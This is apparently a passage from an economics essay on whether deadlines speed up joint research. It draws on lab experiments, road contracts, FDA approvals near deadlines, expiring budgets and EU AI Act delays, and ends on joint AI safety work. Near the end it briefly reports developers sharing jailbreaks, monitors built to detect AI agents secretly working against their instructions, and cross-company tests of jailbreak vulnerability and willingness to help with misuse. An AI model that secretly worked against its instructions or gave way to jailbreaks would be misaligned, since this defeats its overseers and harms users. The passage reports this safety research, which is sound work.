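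Azoulay and Greenblatt measured risk in four ways. They looked at whether a grant produced extreme successes or failures, whether its papers displaced earlier work, whether the scientist had moved away from familiar subjects, and whether the project differed from what others in the field were studying. They then compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth, allowing for differences between scientists, institutions and grants.

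Azoulay and Greenblatt find that the riskiest grants were less likely to be renewed, whichever measure of risk they used. The gap was largest for work that displaced earlier research, at 11.1 percentage points, or about a quarter of the renewal rate. It was smallest for projects that stood out from the field, at 4 points, or about a tenth. Risk also harmed new investigators' chances of renewal more than those of established ones.

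Some of this penalty may be sensible, since a risky project that has failed may not deserve more money. The study infers risk from what a grant produced, so it cannot completely separate a bold choice from a bad result. But patents cited papers from renewed risky grants more often than papers from renewed safer grants, which suggests that reviewers were turning down some valuable work. Novel work was more likely to win renewal, although risk tended to count more heavily against novel work than against other work.

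A scientist who knows about this penalty has a reason to choose a safer project from the start. The data cover only projects that won a first grant, so they do not measure how many scientists made that choice. They also do not compare longer grants with shorter ones. They are more direct evidence that frequent judgement discourages risk than that an end date does.

### How much of this applies to partners

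Defenders of deadlines can reply that the Hughes scientists ran their own laboratories. They had colleagues and competitors, but they did not share one prize with equal partners who could do the work for them, so having more time gave them less temptation to wait. In a joint project, the same extra time might lead to bolder research, or each partner might spend two years hoping the other will start.

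Extending Manso's example to two partners shows both possibilities. Suppose each partner values only their own successes, but they share what they learn about the new method. With five periods, a partner who tries the new method expects 2.54 successes, compared with 2.50 if neither does. A partner who sticks to the conventional method while the other experiments expects 2.74. Exploration is now worth doing, but each partner would prefer the other to do it.

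A shorter deadline does not solve this problem. With three periods, a partner who runs an experiment gives up 0.2 successes, and each partner later gains 0.12. The experiment would still benefit the two together, but neither would choose to run it. The partners stop waiting for each other to explore because neither intends to explore. They might do better to agree on who will experiment and share the loss.

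Defenders can also propose interim reviews to keep partners active over a long horizon. Manso's own model offers some support for this. He finds that an employer who wants exploration must give timely feedback, because researchers need to know whether an experiment has failed so that they can change course. The employer does not have to attach a penalty to that feedback.

Early results can give reviewers useful information. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) reports that within two years, about half of grants from the US National Science Foundation and a third of those from the NIH had produced at least half of the papers they would ever produce. Grants with more early papers also tended to produce more in the long run.

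This is better evidence that reviewers can detect inactivity than that they can recognise promising ambitious work. Counting early papers would favour the quick approach in the calculation at the start of this section, since the ambitious one produces nothing publishable until its first breakthrough and may not look impressive even then. Reviews can also give researchers a new reason to wait, as the halfway review did in Georgiadis's model.

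An interim review is therefore most likely to help if partners have to show what they tried and learned, and can change their approach without losing funding. Reviewers would need enough expertise to tell an honest failure from a lack of effort. Otherwise they would face the same problem as Manso's employer, who cannot reward early failure without also rewarding people who did nothing.

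## What experiments and records show about effort and quality

The case for deadlines assumes that partners in a joint search wait for each other, and that a fixed date makes them stop waiting. Critics reply that people do worse work under a deadline. There is some evidence on each point, but it comes from students in laboratories, road builders, drug reviewers and government buyers, few of whom shared a prize with equal partners.

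### Whether people wait for each other

Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, tested the bandit model of Keller and colleagues on 100 students in Sydney. Each student had two buttons on a screen. The safe button gave 10 points a second. The risky one gave nothing if it was bad, but if it was good it gave 2,500 points at a time at random moments, averaging 25 points a second. Students knew that the risky button had an even chance of being good. They could switch buttons at any time, and they saw what the others in their group of two or three chose and earned.

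In half of the groups, all the risky buttons had the same quality, so when one student got a payout, everyone learned that they should use the risky button. In the other half, the computer set each button's quality separately, so students could learn nothing from each other. The difference between the two halves shows how much people hold back when someone else can do the experimenting.

A simple comparison would exaggerate that difference, because when the buttons are alike, each student also learns from the others' failures and so has good reason to lose hope and stop sooner. Hoelzemann and Klein therefore compared students who should have held the same belief. They focused on beliefs between 0.23 and about 0.35, where a person alone should still use the risky button but a member of a group may do better to let someone else use it. In that range, students used the risky button 51 per cent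 of the time if they could learn from each other and 78 per cent if they could not. The figures were almost identical for groups of two and three.

In pairs with identical buttons, exactly one student was using the risky button for 63 per cent of the time before the first payout, compared with 20 per cent in the other pairs. These students also switched back and forth far more often, which suggests that they were taking turns, the better arrangement that Hörner and Skrzypacz describe, rather than all slowing down together. Students who could learn from each other earned more on average, though for pairs the difference was only marginally significant.

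The students also held back when the risky button was promising enough to be the best choice whatever the others did. Pairs with identical buttons then used it 68 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for other pairs. In groups of three, the gap was 30 percentage points, slightly larger than in the range where the theory predicts free-riding. The gap was significantly larger in the predicted range only for pairs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people do less when they can learn from others, but weaker evidence that they work out when doing less benefits them.

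An earlier experiment, Boyce, Bruner and McKee's *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab* (2016), also found free-riding on information, with a significant strategic effect and a general tendency to experiment too little. Hoelzemann and Klein point out that one of the two players in that game had less to lose by experimenting, so it was obvious who should go first. The players also did not know the initial odds, so they may have been cautious partly because they guessed the odds were poor.

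In both experiments, only the person who took the risk received a payout. Brütt's students shared the prize and still worked harder at first than predicted. In another part of that experiment, some pairs worked on one project together, while in others each partner had a separate project and a success in either one paid both. When effort was hidden, students put in 61 per cent on a joint project and 50 per cent on separate ones, though the theory predicts less effort on a joint project (34 per cent) than on separate ones (47 per cent). Working on the same project seems to have made the students feel more like a team, which may explain their high initial effort.

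Brütt's second-stage results give less support to deadlines. Students on a joint project with hidden effort had no reason left to wait, yet they put in only 34 per cent effort, against a predicted 65. Part of the shortfall makes sense, because their harder work in the first stage had left them more discouraged. But they still gave the project a 32 per cent chance of being feasible, and at that belief they would have earned the most with an effort of about 53 per cent. The students did not make the maximum effort just before the end that Bonatti and Hörner's argument depends on.

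### The missing experiment

Neither Brütt nor Hoelzemann and Klein varied the deadline. Brütt stopped every project after two stages. Hoelzemann and Klein ended each game at a random moment, after two minutes on average, so the students could not predict when it would end. The direct test of Bonatti and Hörner's argument would be an experiment on joint search with hidden effort in which some pairs have a deadline and others have a later one or none. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

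Such an experiment should be able to show whether a deadline makes partners work sooner. In the running example, 34 per cent of pairs with the best deadline succeed by that date, compared with 14 per cent of those with no deadline. With about 70 pairs in each condition, an experimenter would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference that large.

Showing that the deadline leaves partners better off would be much harder. The predicted gain is only 0.003 of a prize, while luck moves each partner's payoff by about half a prize either way. Detecting the gain from payoffs alone would take hundreds of thousands of pairs, so the experimenter would instead have to measure effort and calculate what it was worth.

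The result could also count against using any deadline. If pairs without a deadline work as hard from the start as Brütt's students did, there is no delay for a deadline to prevent, and it can only reduce the time they have.

### Hard deadlines for people working alone

In *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, Bisin and Hyndman (2019) compared students in New York with and without deadlines, but each student worked alone. They paid the students to put lists of 150 or 200 words into alphabetical order. The students worked in their own time, on a website that showed whether a list contained a mistake but not where.

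In the main part of the experiment, students had two weeks to complete three lists for $15 each. One group of 61 students had only a final deadline. Another 69 had evenly spaced deadlines, one for each list, and a third group of 67 could set their own. A student who missed a deadline could no longer earn anything for that list.

Students with no intermediate deadlines completed 47.0 per cent of their lists, those with imposed deadlines 40.6 per cent, and those who could set their own 36.8 per cent. Only the difference between 47.0 and 36.8 per cent is statistically significant. In a smaller experiment with one list and one week, students who could set a deadline completed 57 per cent of their lists, against 46 per cent for those who could not, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

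The timing of the work resembles what happens in Bonatti and Hörner's model. Students with imposed deadlines hurried to finish just before each one, and when the deadlines for the first two lists arrived, they had completed at least as many as students without deadlines. But the students without deadlines kept working and eventually overtook them. In this case, the deadlines seem to have prevented more work than they brought forward.

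The rush before the deadline, which Külpmann's model also predicts, left students too little time to correct their mistakes. Those who started a list within a few hours of its deadline had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing it, compared with at least 70 per cent for those who started a week or more before. Some of that gap may exist because more capable students start earlier.

Giving up on one list also made students less likely to try the next. Of those who tried the first list and gave up, 92 per cent never attempted the second. Yet before they began, students had put their chance of completing all three lists at between 83 and 90 per cent.

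Between a third and three-fifths of the students who could set a deadline for their first list did so, depending on the session. Those who set deadlines completed 33 per cent of lists, compared with 40 per cent for those who did not. This comparison is weak evidence of the deadlines' effect, since students who expected to struggle may have been more likely to set them.

*Interim Deadline for Procrastinators* (Razumovskii, 2023) uses a model to explain how a self-imposed deadline can backfire. People in the model give extra weight to the present, so they put in less effort each day than they had planned. An interim deadline makes them catch up in a burst just before it. People who understand this bias in themselves set a deadline that helps them. Those who underestimate it may set a bad one, and if their bias is mild, the deadline does more harm than good.

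In the model, someone who gives future rewards 90 per cent of their proper weight does 90 per cent of the ideal amount of work but loses only 1 per cent of the project's value, so a deadline can do little to help. At a weight of 50 per cent, the loss is 25 per cent, and even a badly chosen deadline can be an improvement.

Other experiments on individuals give deadlines little more support. Bisin and Hyndman describe an experiment in which Burger, Charness and Lynham (2011) paid students to study for 75 hours over five weeks and found that weekly targets did not help more of them finish. Before Ariely and Wertenbroch's paper was retracted, Bisin and Hyndman also reanalysed its data. In the first of the paper's two studies, they found no significant gain from deadlines on the assignments that had them.

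These students had no partner to wait for, so this evidence doesn't test whether deadlines reduce free-riding. It does show a drawback of deadlines that the models of partnership leave out. In those models, an hour of work is as productive on the last day as on any other, but people in a hurry make mistakes and may be too discouraged afterwards to try again. The same would probably be true of partners in a joint project.

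### Penalties for late roadworks

Road builders who miss a deadline usually still have to finish the job and pay a penalty for each day they are late. In *Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts and Risk*, Lewis and Bajari (2011) studied highway contracts in Minnesota using daily records of planned work, hours worked and delays. The sample had 466 projects, according to Curated SQL's *Road Construction Incentive Contracts And R*.

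Daily records are useful because they show how a contractor responds to unexpected events. A delay caused by bad weather, for example, has nothing to do with the contractor's character or the project's difficulty. Lewis and Bajari found that contractors changed how hard they worked after such surprises, as one would expect if they were trying to avoid a penalty at the lowest cost.

Suppose a contractor has 100 days to finish a job and pays a $5,500 penalty for each day beyond that. Finishing one day sooner costs $1,000 in overtime, a second day costs another $2,000, a third another $3,000, and so on. If the job is on course to take 110 days, the contractor pays overtime to save five days and accepts the penalty for the other five, because saving a sixth would cost $6,000. If the job is on course to take 103 days, the contractor saves three. If it is on course to take 95, the contractor has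 no reason to hurry.

But the roadworks delay drivers every day they last, both before and after the deadline. If each day costs drivers $8,500, saving eight days is worthwhile in all three cases. A contract could achieve this by charging the contractor $8,500 a day from the start of the work, without setting a deadline.

Lewis and Bajari estimate that more efficient contract terms in Minnesota would bring a net benefit worth 22.5 per cent of the contract value, mainly by reducing traffic delays. Contractors' costs would become less predictable, but their standard deviation would rise by less than 1 per cent of the contract value.

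These figures come from simulations, so they depend on how well the model describes contractors' costs. In a related study, *Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives*, Lewis and Bajari (2011) compared contracts that had actually used different terms and found that drivers gained substantially more from faster completion than the government paid in higher bids. They put the net gain at $359 million, or 6.8 per cent of the total contract value, and estimated that the best policy would have raised it to $1.52 billion.

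This is the section's most favourable evidence on effort. The firms had real money at stake and clearly responded to the terms. But each contractor was solely responsible for a job that was certain to be possible, and an engineer could check whether it was complete. The calculations also count only delays and building costs, so they would leave out any harm from a hurried job that wore out early.

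The road contracts suggest that joint research could reward partners for each week they save instead of setting a single deadline. Campbell and colleagues' shrinking payment works in the same way. This approach requires someone to judge when the work is finished, which is easier for a road than for a theory.

### Drug approvals just before a deadline

The best-known evidence that deadlines harm quality comes from drug regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on 90 per cent of new drugs within ten months of an application, or six months for priority drugs. It is not legally required to meet these targets, but its performance affects the renewal of the fees that help pay for its reviews. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001.

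Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before its deadline with drugs that it approved at other times. They found that 14 per cent of the drugs approved just before the deadline later turned out to have serious safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of the others. These included problems that led the FDA to withdraw a drug or require a "black box" warning, its most prominent kind.

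The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers and sent the journal a detailed letter disputing them. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, a senior FDA official, also said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. But the study placed fewer than a third of its drugs in that group, so the two sides may have been counting different things.

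Carpenter then published corrected results, along with the raw data and a 151-page memo. In the memo, he admitted that the study had left out four or five black box warnings, but said that the FDA had missed many as well. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected results showed that 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline had severe safety problems, compared with 5 per cent of the 226 others.

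The correction left most of the gap in place, but the percentages are based on small numbers, about 13 drugs with warnings in one group and 11 in the other. A gap of this size would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. Yet if the researchers had missed another five warnings among the 226 other drugs, that group's rate would rise to 7 per cent and the result would be borderline.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) used a larger data set than Carpenter's earlier work and found that FDA decisions clustered just before deadlines, and that drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, object that the analysis omits obvious confounding variables and that the data contain several clear errors.

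Confounding is a serious concern because the FDA does not choose at random which drugs to approve at the last minute. Reviewers can approve a straightforward drug early, so the ones still waiting as the deadline approaches are probably more doubtful on average. They might have had more safety problems even if reviewers had taken another six months. But drugs approved after the deadline are probably doubtful too, and the study counted them among the "others", which would make the gap look smaller. To separate the effect of haste from the difficulty of the drug, researchers would need deadlines that varied for reasons unrelated to the drugs.

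The pile-up is easier to accept than the harm, and Throckmorton's remark supports it. If the harm is real, it would show that a group of experts can meet a deadline by lowering its standards without anyone noticing for years. It would not show that the deadlines were a mistake overall, because patients also benefit from getting good drugs sooner.

### Money that expires

Government agencies face another kind of deadline when their budgets expire at the end of the financial year. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that US federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the year as in an average week. Among $130 billion worth of information technology projects, those that began in the last week were 2.2 to 5.6 times as likely to have a quality rating below the middle of the scale.

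Agencies sensibly hold money back during the year in case they need it for something unexpected. If nothing comes up, they have to spend it quickly or lose it, and by then the best available use may be a poor one. The deadline applies to the choice of project, and the work itself may go on for years. In this respect the study is closer to the earlier evidence on grants and scientific risk than to the drug reviews.

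Liebman and Mahoney also looked at the Department of Justice, which can keep unspent technology money for later years. Its technology spending rose only slightly at the end of the year, and the projects it started then were no worse than the rest. One department is limited evidence, and it may differ from the others in other ways. Still, the comparison suggests that the higher spending and worse projects elsewhere in September, when the financial year ends, result from the threat of losing the money rather than from something else about that month.

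A research partnership could have the same problem if its funder takes back any money left unspent by a certain date. Partners who have waited for each other all year would then have a reason to spend the money on whatever they can start immediately. The funder would see a burst of activity and might think the deadline had worked.

### Ending the work or penalising lateness

These studies differ both in who did the work and in what a missed date meant for them.

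| Study | Who did the work | Did they share a prize? | What happened at the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoelzemann and Klein | Groups of two or three students | No, only information | There was no date; the game ended at random |
| Brütt | Pairs of students | Yes | The project ended |
| Bisin and Hyndman | Individual students | No | Work on that list ended, with no pay for an unfinished one |
| Lewis and Bajari | Construction firms, each with its own contract | No | Work went on, with a penalty for each day |
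| Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn | Reviewers in one agency | Not in the sense of the models | Work could go on, but delays put fees at risk |
| Liebman and Mahoney | Government agencies | No | Unspent money was lost |

The last column matters because the models of Bonatti and Hörner and of Campbell and colleagues assume that the deadline actually ends the project. Penalties for lateness are more common in practice, but they may seem unable to have the same effect.

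The running example suggests that a penalty for lateness can sometimes have the same effect as a hard deadline. With the best deadline of about seven months, the partners' belief has fallen to 0.24 by the last day. Suppose a late breakthrough earns a smaller prize than one made on time. A unit of effort costs 0.2, so further work is worthwhile to a partner only if the late prize is at least 0.2/0.24, or 83 per cent, of the full one. A penalty of more than about 17 per cent of the prize therefore makes the partners stop at the deadline.

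More hopeful partners need a much larger penalty. If they start with a belief of 0.9, the best deadline is 1.13 years, and at that point they still give the project a 48 per cent chance of being feasible. Only a penalty of more than 59 per cent would stop them from continuing past the deadline. With a smaller one, they would carry on, which might be good for the project. But because they would know this in advance, they could start waiting for each other again.

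The evidence on quality depends more on who is harmed by bad work. An FDA reviewer does not take the drug under review, and an official who buys a computer system in September may never use it. Partners who share the benefit of a discovery have more reason to care whether it is sound, so they may be less willing to rush. This incentive is weaker if flaws take years to appear or mostly harm people outside the partnership.

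## Whether a deadline holds when it arrives

Partners who set a deadline have to end the project themselves, and when the day comes they may have good reasons to carry on. If they expect this from the start, the deadline won't discourage free-riding even in the period before it arrives.

### Why partners would rather have more time

In the running example, the best deadline falls after about seven months. By then the partners' belief that the project can succeed has dropped to 0.24, but effort is worthwhile as long as that belief is above 0.2. Each partner would expect to gain about 0.025 of a prize by searching past the deadline, so neither would object to ignoring it.

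Now suppose both partners expect the deadline to be extended. A partner who does little on the first day can still hope for a breakthrough after the seventh month, so an early success matters less. With a firm deadline, a unit of effort on the first day improves that partner's position by 0.20 in expectation, just enough to offset the effort. If an extension is certain, the improvement is only 0.17, and each partner would rather let the other begin. A shorter deadline doesn't help, because they would extend that one too, so they work part time, as they would without a deadline.

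A deadline that might slip is much more useful than one that certainly will. Suppose an outside body decides on extensions, and the partners think it is as likely to grant one as to refuse. A deadline of just under six months still makes them work full time, and it keeps about three-quarters of the small gain from a firm deadline. If they think the chance of an extension is nine in ten, the deadline has to come after only three months.

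The partners in Campbell and colleagues' model have less reason to ask for more time, because neither would work for a second success once either has succeeded. In the example with a deadline of 1.95 years, they would want to continue only if both had failed, which happens about 2 per cent of the time.

Expecting an extension even in that rare case weakens the incentive to work. With a firm deadline, a unit of effort on the last day just covers its cost of 0.40. If the partners would carry on after a double failure, each could expect 0.60 from doing so, and a success that prevented a double failure would add only 0.40 instead of 1. The average value of a unit of effort would fall to 0.31, which is less than its cost, so the partners would work less before the deadline and fail more often.

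Zhang (2015) surveyed 105 professional product developers for *Deadlines in Product Development*. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 3.8 to the statement that some products are still worth continuing at the deadline, and 3.6 to the statement that their company enforces hard deadlines. These are their impressions, not records of decisions, but they suggest that firms sometimes stop work they would like to continue. Zhang also cites a survey of 8,000 software projects, more than 80 per cent of which missed their deadlines.

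### Funders who cannot refuse more money

The economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" for the position of socialist enterprises that knew the state would cover their losses. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) explains why a funder might keep paying even without political pressure.

In their model, an entrepreneur asks a bank for one unit of money. A good project pays off after one period, but a slow one needs a second unit. The bank can't tell which kind it is funding until it has lent the first unit.

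Suppose, for example, that a finished slow project may sell for 4, and the bank can improve the chance of a sale by supervising the work. Its best option is to spend 1.5 on supervision for a 75 per cent chance of a sale, so finishing the project is worth 4 × 0.75 − 1.5 = 1.5. The project needs 2 units of funding in all, so a bank that recognised it as slow at the outset would refuse to fund it. But once the bank has spent the first unit, it can spend one more and get 1.5 back. It therefore pays, and entrepreneurs with slow projects apply because they know it will.

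The bank would like to promise not to pay, but it would break that promise. Dewatripont and Maskin show that it can escape this problem if it has no money left and needs a second bank to supply the extra unit. The second bank can't see how well the first has supervised. If it expected a 75 per cent chance of a sale, it would ask for 1.33 of the 4. That would leave the first bank with 2.67, so it would supervise less, and the chance would fall to 50 per cent. If the second bank foresaw this, it would ask for 2, which would reduce supervision again. These steps assume that the cost of supervision rises with the square of the chance of a sale. After two more rounds, nothing remains for the first bank, and the refinancing falls through. Entrepreneurs with slow projects then have no reason to apply.

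The drawback of this discipline is that small lenders also cannot support projects that are slow but very profitable, so good entrepreneurs choose quick, modest ones instead. Dewatripont and Maskin show that an economy can get stuck in this pattern even though everyone would be better off with large lenders and long projects. This resembles the worry that deadlines push researchers towards shallow questions.

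Public funders may find it even harder to stop funding a project at its deadline. A lender that counts the entrepreneur's benefit as well as its own profit will refinance more readily, and a research agency is likewise supposed to care about more than its own budget.

Unlike these entrepreneurs, partners in a joint search have a project that was worth starting, so a firm date changes how fast they work rather than whether they apply. But Dewatripont and Maskin expect a similar result if a project is slow because the entrepreneur makes too little effort. A believable threat to stop the project would then make the entrepreneur finish early without a bonus.

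### Managers who keep adding to the work

A deadline can also slip because the project grows. Georgiadis, Lippman and Tang (2014), in *Project design with limited commitment and teams*, study a manager who sets a project's size while a team works on it. A larger project is worth more but takes longer. The team members receive a fixed share of the project's value on completion, and they work harder as they near it.

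A manager is tempted to add requirements as a project nears completion. The team is working faster by then, so an extra feature adds less delay than it would have early on, while its value hasn't changed. The manager also doesn't have to do the extra work. A manager who can't commit to a project's size in advance therefore keeps extending it, and the workers, who expect this, work less from the start.

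The table applies the formulas of Georgiadis and colleagues to two workers who share half the project's value, with a discount rate of 10 per cent a year. Payoffs are in the same units as the project's value.

| Who decides what | Size of project | Years taken | Manager's payoff | Each worker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager fixes the size at the start | 4.90 | 12.7 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Manager decides when to stop as work proceeds | 6.67 | 16.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
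| Workers choose the size | 3.75 | 10.4 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| Manager fixes the date, and workers deliver what they have | 3.00 | 7.7 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

In this example, everyone does better with the fixed date than with a manager, even one who can commit to a project size. The fixed date also produces the smallest project, less than half the size a manager who cannot commit ends up with.

The fixed date works because the manager accepts whatever the workers have finished by then. A manager could try to demand more by also fixing the project's size, but would then have to throw away a nearly finished project if the workers fell short. Georgiadis and colleagues argue that the manager would always prefer to renegotiate, and that the workers, knowing this, would behave as if they had no deadline.

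A deadline should be easier to keep when unfinished work has some value. A team can publish a report with fewer chapters, but half a proof may be worth nothing. In Bonatti and Hörner's model, the partners' work is worth nothing until they have a breakthrough, so a deadline should be harder for them to keep.

Partners without a manager can also change their minds about how much to do. Bowen, Georgiadis and Lambert (2016), in *Collective Choice in Dynamic Public Good Provision*, find that when two partners of different ability choose a project's scope together, their preferences are inconsistent over time.

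### What makes a date credible

Charging partners to extend a deadline can hold them to it. In the running example, a fee of just over 0.025 of a prize each would be enough, since they would gain only that much from an extension. Promising projects need a much larger fee, because partners who start with a belief of 0.9 would each pay up to about 0.22 of a prize to continue past their best deadline.

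A fee for extending the deadline has to go to somebody outside the partnership, because partners who owed it to each other would cancel it. Even then, the deadline may not hold. If the fee is more than the extension is worth to the partners, they won't pay it and the outsider gets nothing, so both sides would do better to agree on a smaller fee. The deadline therefore holds only if the outsider cannot or will not bargain.

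An outside decision-maker can help in other ways. Boukouras (2015), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, models a worker who benefits from every extra period of employment, and finds that the owner may gain by hiring a manager on a short-term contract. In large organisations, other people's plans can also help a deadline hold. Zhang reports that LEGO publishes calendar dates for its development reviews in company guidelines, which are laborious to revise. When a component of Adobe's Creative Suite 3 fell behind, Adobe warned the component's developer that it would be left out of the launch. The threat was credible because the rest of the product could launch without it.

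Funding that expires makes a deadline even firmer, because an extension may require a new budget or even a new law. But it can also cause hurried spending, as it did at US agencies at the end of the financial year. The monitoring date that Georgiadis proposes does not depend on a threat to cancel the project, provided that the partners cannot move the next check to an earlier date.

Reputation gives partners acting alone only a weak reason to keep a deadline. Suppose they start a new project every year, and one extension would make all their later deadlines worthless. Keeping the deadline would then be worth about 0.03 of a prize to each partner over all future projects, barely more than the 0.025 each would gain by extending it. If they started a project only every two years, they would extend it. A funder with hundreds of projects has more to lose, because one generous extension may change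 what all its other researchers expect.

### The European Union's dates for AI rules

A legislature has particular trouble binding itself, because it can amend its own laws. The European Union's AI Act is a test of whether a public authority can hold to dates that affect AI developers, although it does not concern partners who share a prize.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to begin in stages until 2 August 2027. Article 56 set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code of practice that explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties. The European Commission published the code on 10 July, ten weeks late.

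The code was late, but it arrived about three weeks before a second deadline, 2 August 2025. The developers' duties began on that date, and the Commission could set common rules itself if there was no adequate code by then. The delay left developers less time to prepare but did not postpone their duties.

The start dates of the duties for high-risk AI systems moved much further. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed the duties for systems used in sensitive areas, such as recruitment and law enforcement, by sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems that are products, or safety components of products, already covered by EU safety law, it delayed the duties by twelve months, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

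For most of the preceding year, companies could not be sure which dates would apply. The European Commission made its proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), on 19 November 2025. Negotiators expected to agree in late April 2026 but missed that date too, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), because they disagreed about products covered by safety law. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the final text on 16 June. The August deadline made lawmakers hurry to postpone it, and the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original duties would have begun.

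Some dates moved, but according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), duties to be open about the use of AI still applied from 2 August 2026. Lawmakers gave providers of generative systems already on the market four more months to meet one of these duties, marking AI-generated content.

The postponement can also exempt systems launched during the extra months from the high-risk duties for longer than the delay, because a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Companies with nearly finished products also have a reason to launch them just before the duties begin, and a safety deadline should not encourage that rush.

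### Weak commitment or a date nobody could meet

The European Union says it delayed the duties because the technical standards and guidance companies needed to comply were not ready on time, and neither were the national authorities that would supervise them. It says applying the duties anyway would have risked a significant increase in costs.

The law already described the duties, so a company could have tried to meet them by the deadline without finished standards, though at greater expense and with less certainty that it had done enough. The lack of national authorities and of the bodies that assess certain systems would have been harder to work around. But governments were responsible for setting up those authorities, and the same governments voted for the postponement in the Council. Because lawmakers helped to cause this shortage, it is a weaker excuse for the delay than one they could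 not have prevented.

There is also evidence that EU policymakers changed their minds. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* presents the proposal as part of a programme to strengthen competitiveness and reduce regulatory burdens. The amendment also relaxes some duties unrelated to the late standards. For example, the original Act required companies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but companies must now take measures to support that understanding.

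Lawmakers mostly kept the date for the transparency duties, though, and postponed the duties for which companies lacked standards and supervisors. If they had simply wanted to give way, they could have postponed both. The code of practice was late but was finished before the duties began, so its delay looks even less like weak commitment. The high-risk delay seems to have come from both weak commitment and the lack of standards and supervisors. The reasons given in the amendment cannot show which mattered more, because weakly committed lawmakers would probably have given the same reasons.

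Records of the work itself would be better evidence. If the people writing the standards had believed the August 2026 deadline would hold, they would probably have added staff and meetings as it approached, and perhaps dropped less important parts. A steady pace that sped up only after the postponement would suggest that they never expected the date to hold. Companies' spending on compliance before November 2025 would show what the companies expected. It would also help to know whether anyone warned early that the standards needed more time, because a warning in 2024 is more convincing than one made close to the date.

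The new dates will provide another test. By 2 September 2027, three months before the first group of duties begins, the Commission has to publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after their launch. If the guidance, standards and authorities are ready and lawmakers postpone the duties again, weak commitment will be the natural explanation. If the preparations are late again, the cause will be harder to identify, because people who expect another extension have less reason to finish on time. A deadline that nobody could meet by 2026 might have been feasible if everyone had believed in 2024 that it would hold. In the running example, partners who count on more time reach the deadline with less done and could truthfully report that they need longer.

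Lawmakers could avoid some of this by starting the duties a fixed time after the standards are ready. Companies would then never face duties without the means to meet them. But anyone who wanted to delay the duties, including any companies that help to write the standards, could do so by delaying the standards. A final date that applies whether or not the standards are ready would limit this delay, but only if lawmakers were willing to enforce it.

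## How far joint AI safety research fits these models

The European Union's deadlines bind each AI developer separately. Developers also do some safety research together, and a fixed deadline might change how hard they work on it. But most of this joint work looks different from two partners searching for the same breakthrough.

### What developers do together

The main joint body is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. The forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs, five technical reports and one research update up to July 2026. Judging by their titles, most set out definitions, thresholds or good practice for work that each company does on its own. One from January 2026 is about monitoring an AI system through its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

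Under an agreement from March 2025, members also privately tell each other about weaknesses in their AI systems, attempts to attack those systems, and dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026, members have shared collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a system's safeguards), and the Forum plans to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership.

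The founding members and several philanthropists also pay other people to do research through their AI Safety Fund, which has had a little over $10 million since October 2023. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed 11 projects, chosen from more than 100 proposals, that had received over $5 million between them. One grantee, the safety organisation Apollo Research, is building monitors that detect when an AI agent is secretly working against its instructions. The fund is closer to Moroni's employer than to a partnership, because the companies share the cost but not the work. They may be tempted to give too little, but they cannot put off effort in the hope that another company will succeed first.

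In the summer of 2025, two leading rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, worked together more directly by testing each other's AI systems. Each company ran its internal tests on systems the other had already released, and each relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude systems were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but more vulnerable to jailbreaks than its own o3 and o4-mini. On questions likely to lead an AI system to invent an answer, the Claude systems refused up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's refused less often and made up more answers.

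According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), Anthropic's tests found no serious misalignment in any of the systems, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse. The two companies published their findings at the same time. The project was more an exchange of tests than a joint search. There was little room for free-riding because neither company could leave its half of the work to the other, and each could see on publication day what the other had done.

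Researchers from different companies also write papers together. In one described by Anthropic, members of its Fellows programme and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, generated over 300,000 scenarios that force an AI system to choose between competing principles. They found that systems from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often responded very differently. Developers can also help each other without any agreement. Anthropic has released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to test other AI systems, and its rivals can use it.

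### The exchange on measuring capability

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published figures that companies normally keep to themselves. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released measurements of how well OpenAI's systems predict text before the later stages of training. The measure is log-perplexity. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words) it is

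L = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ,

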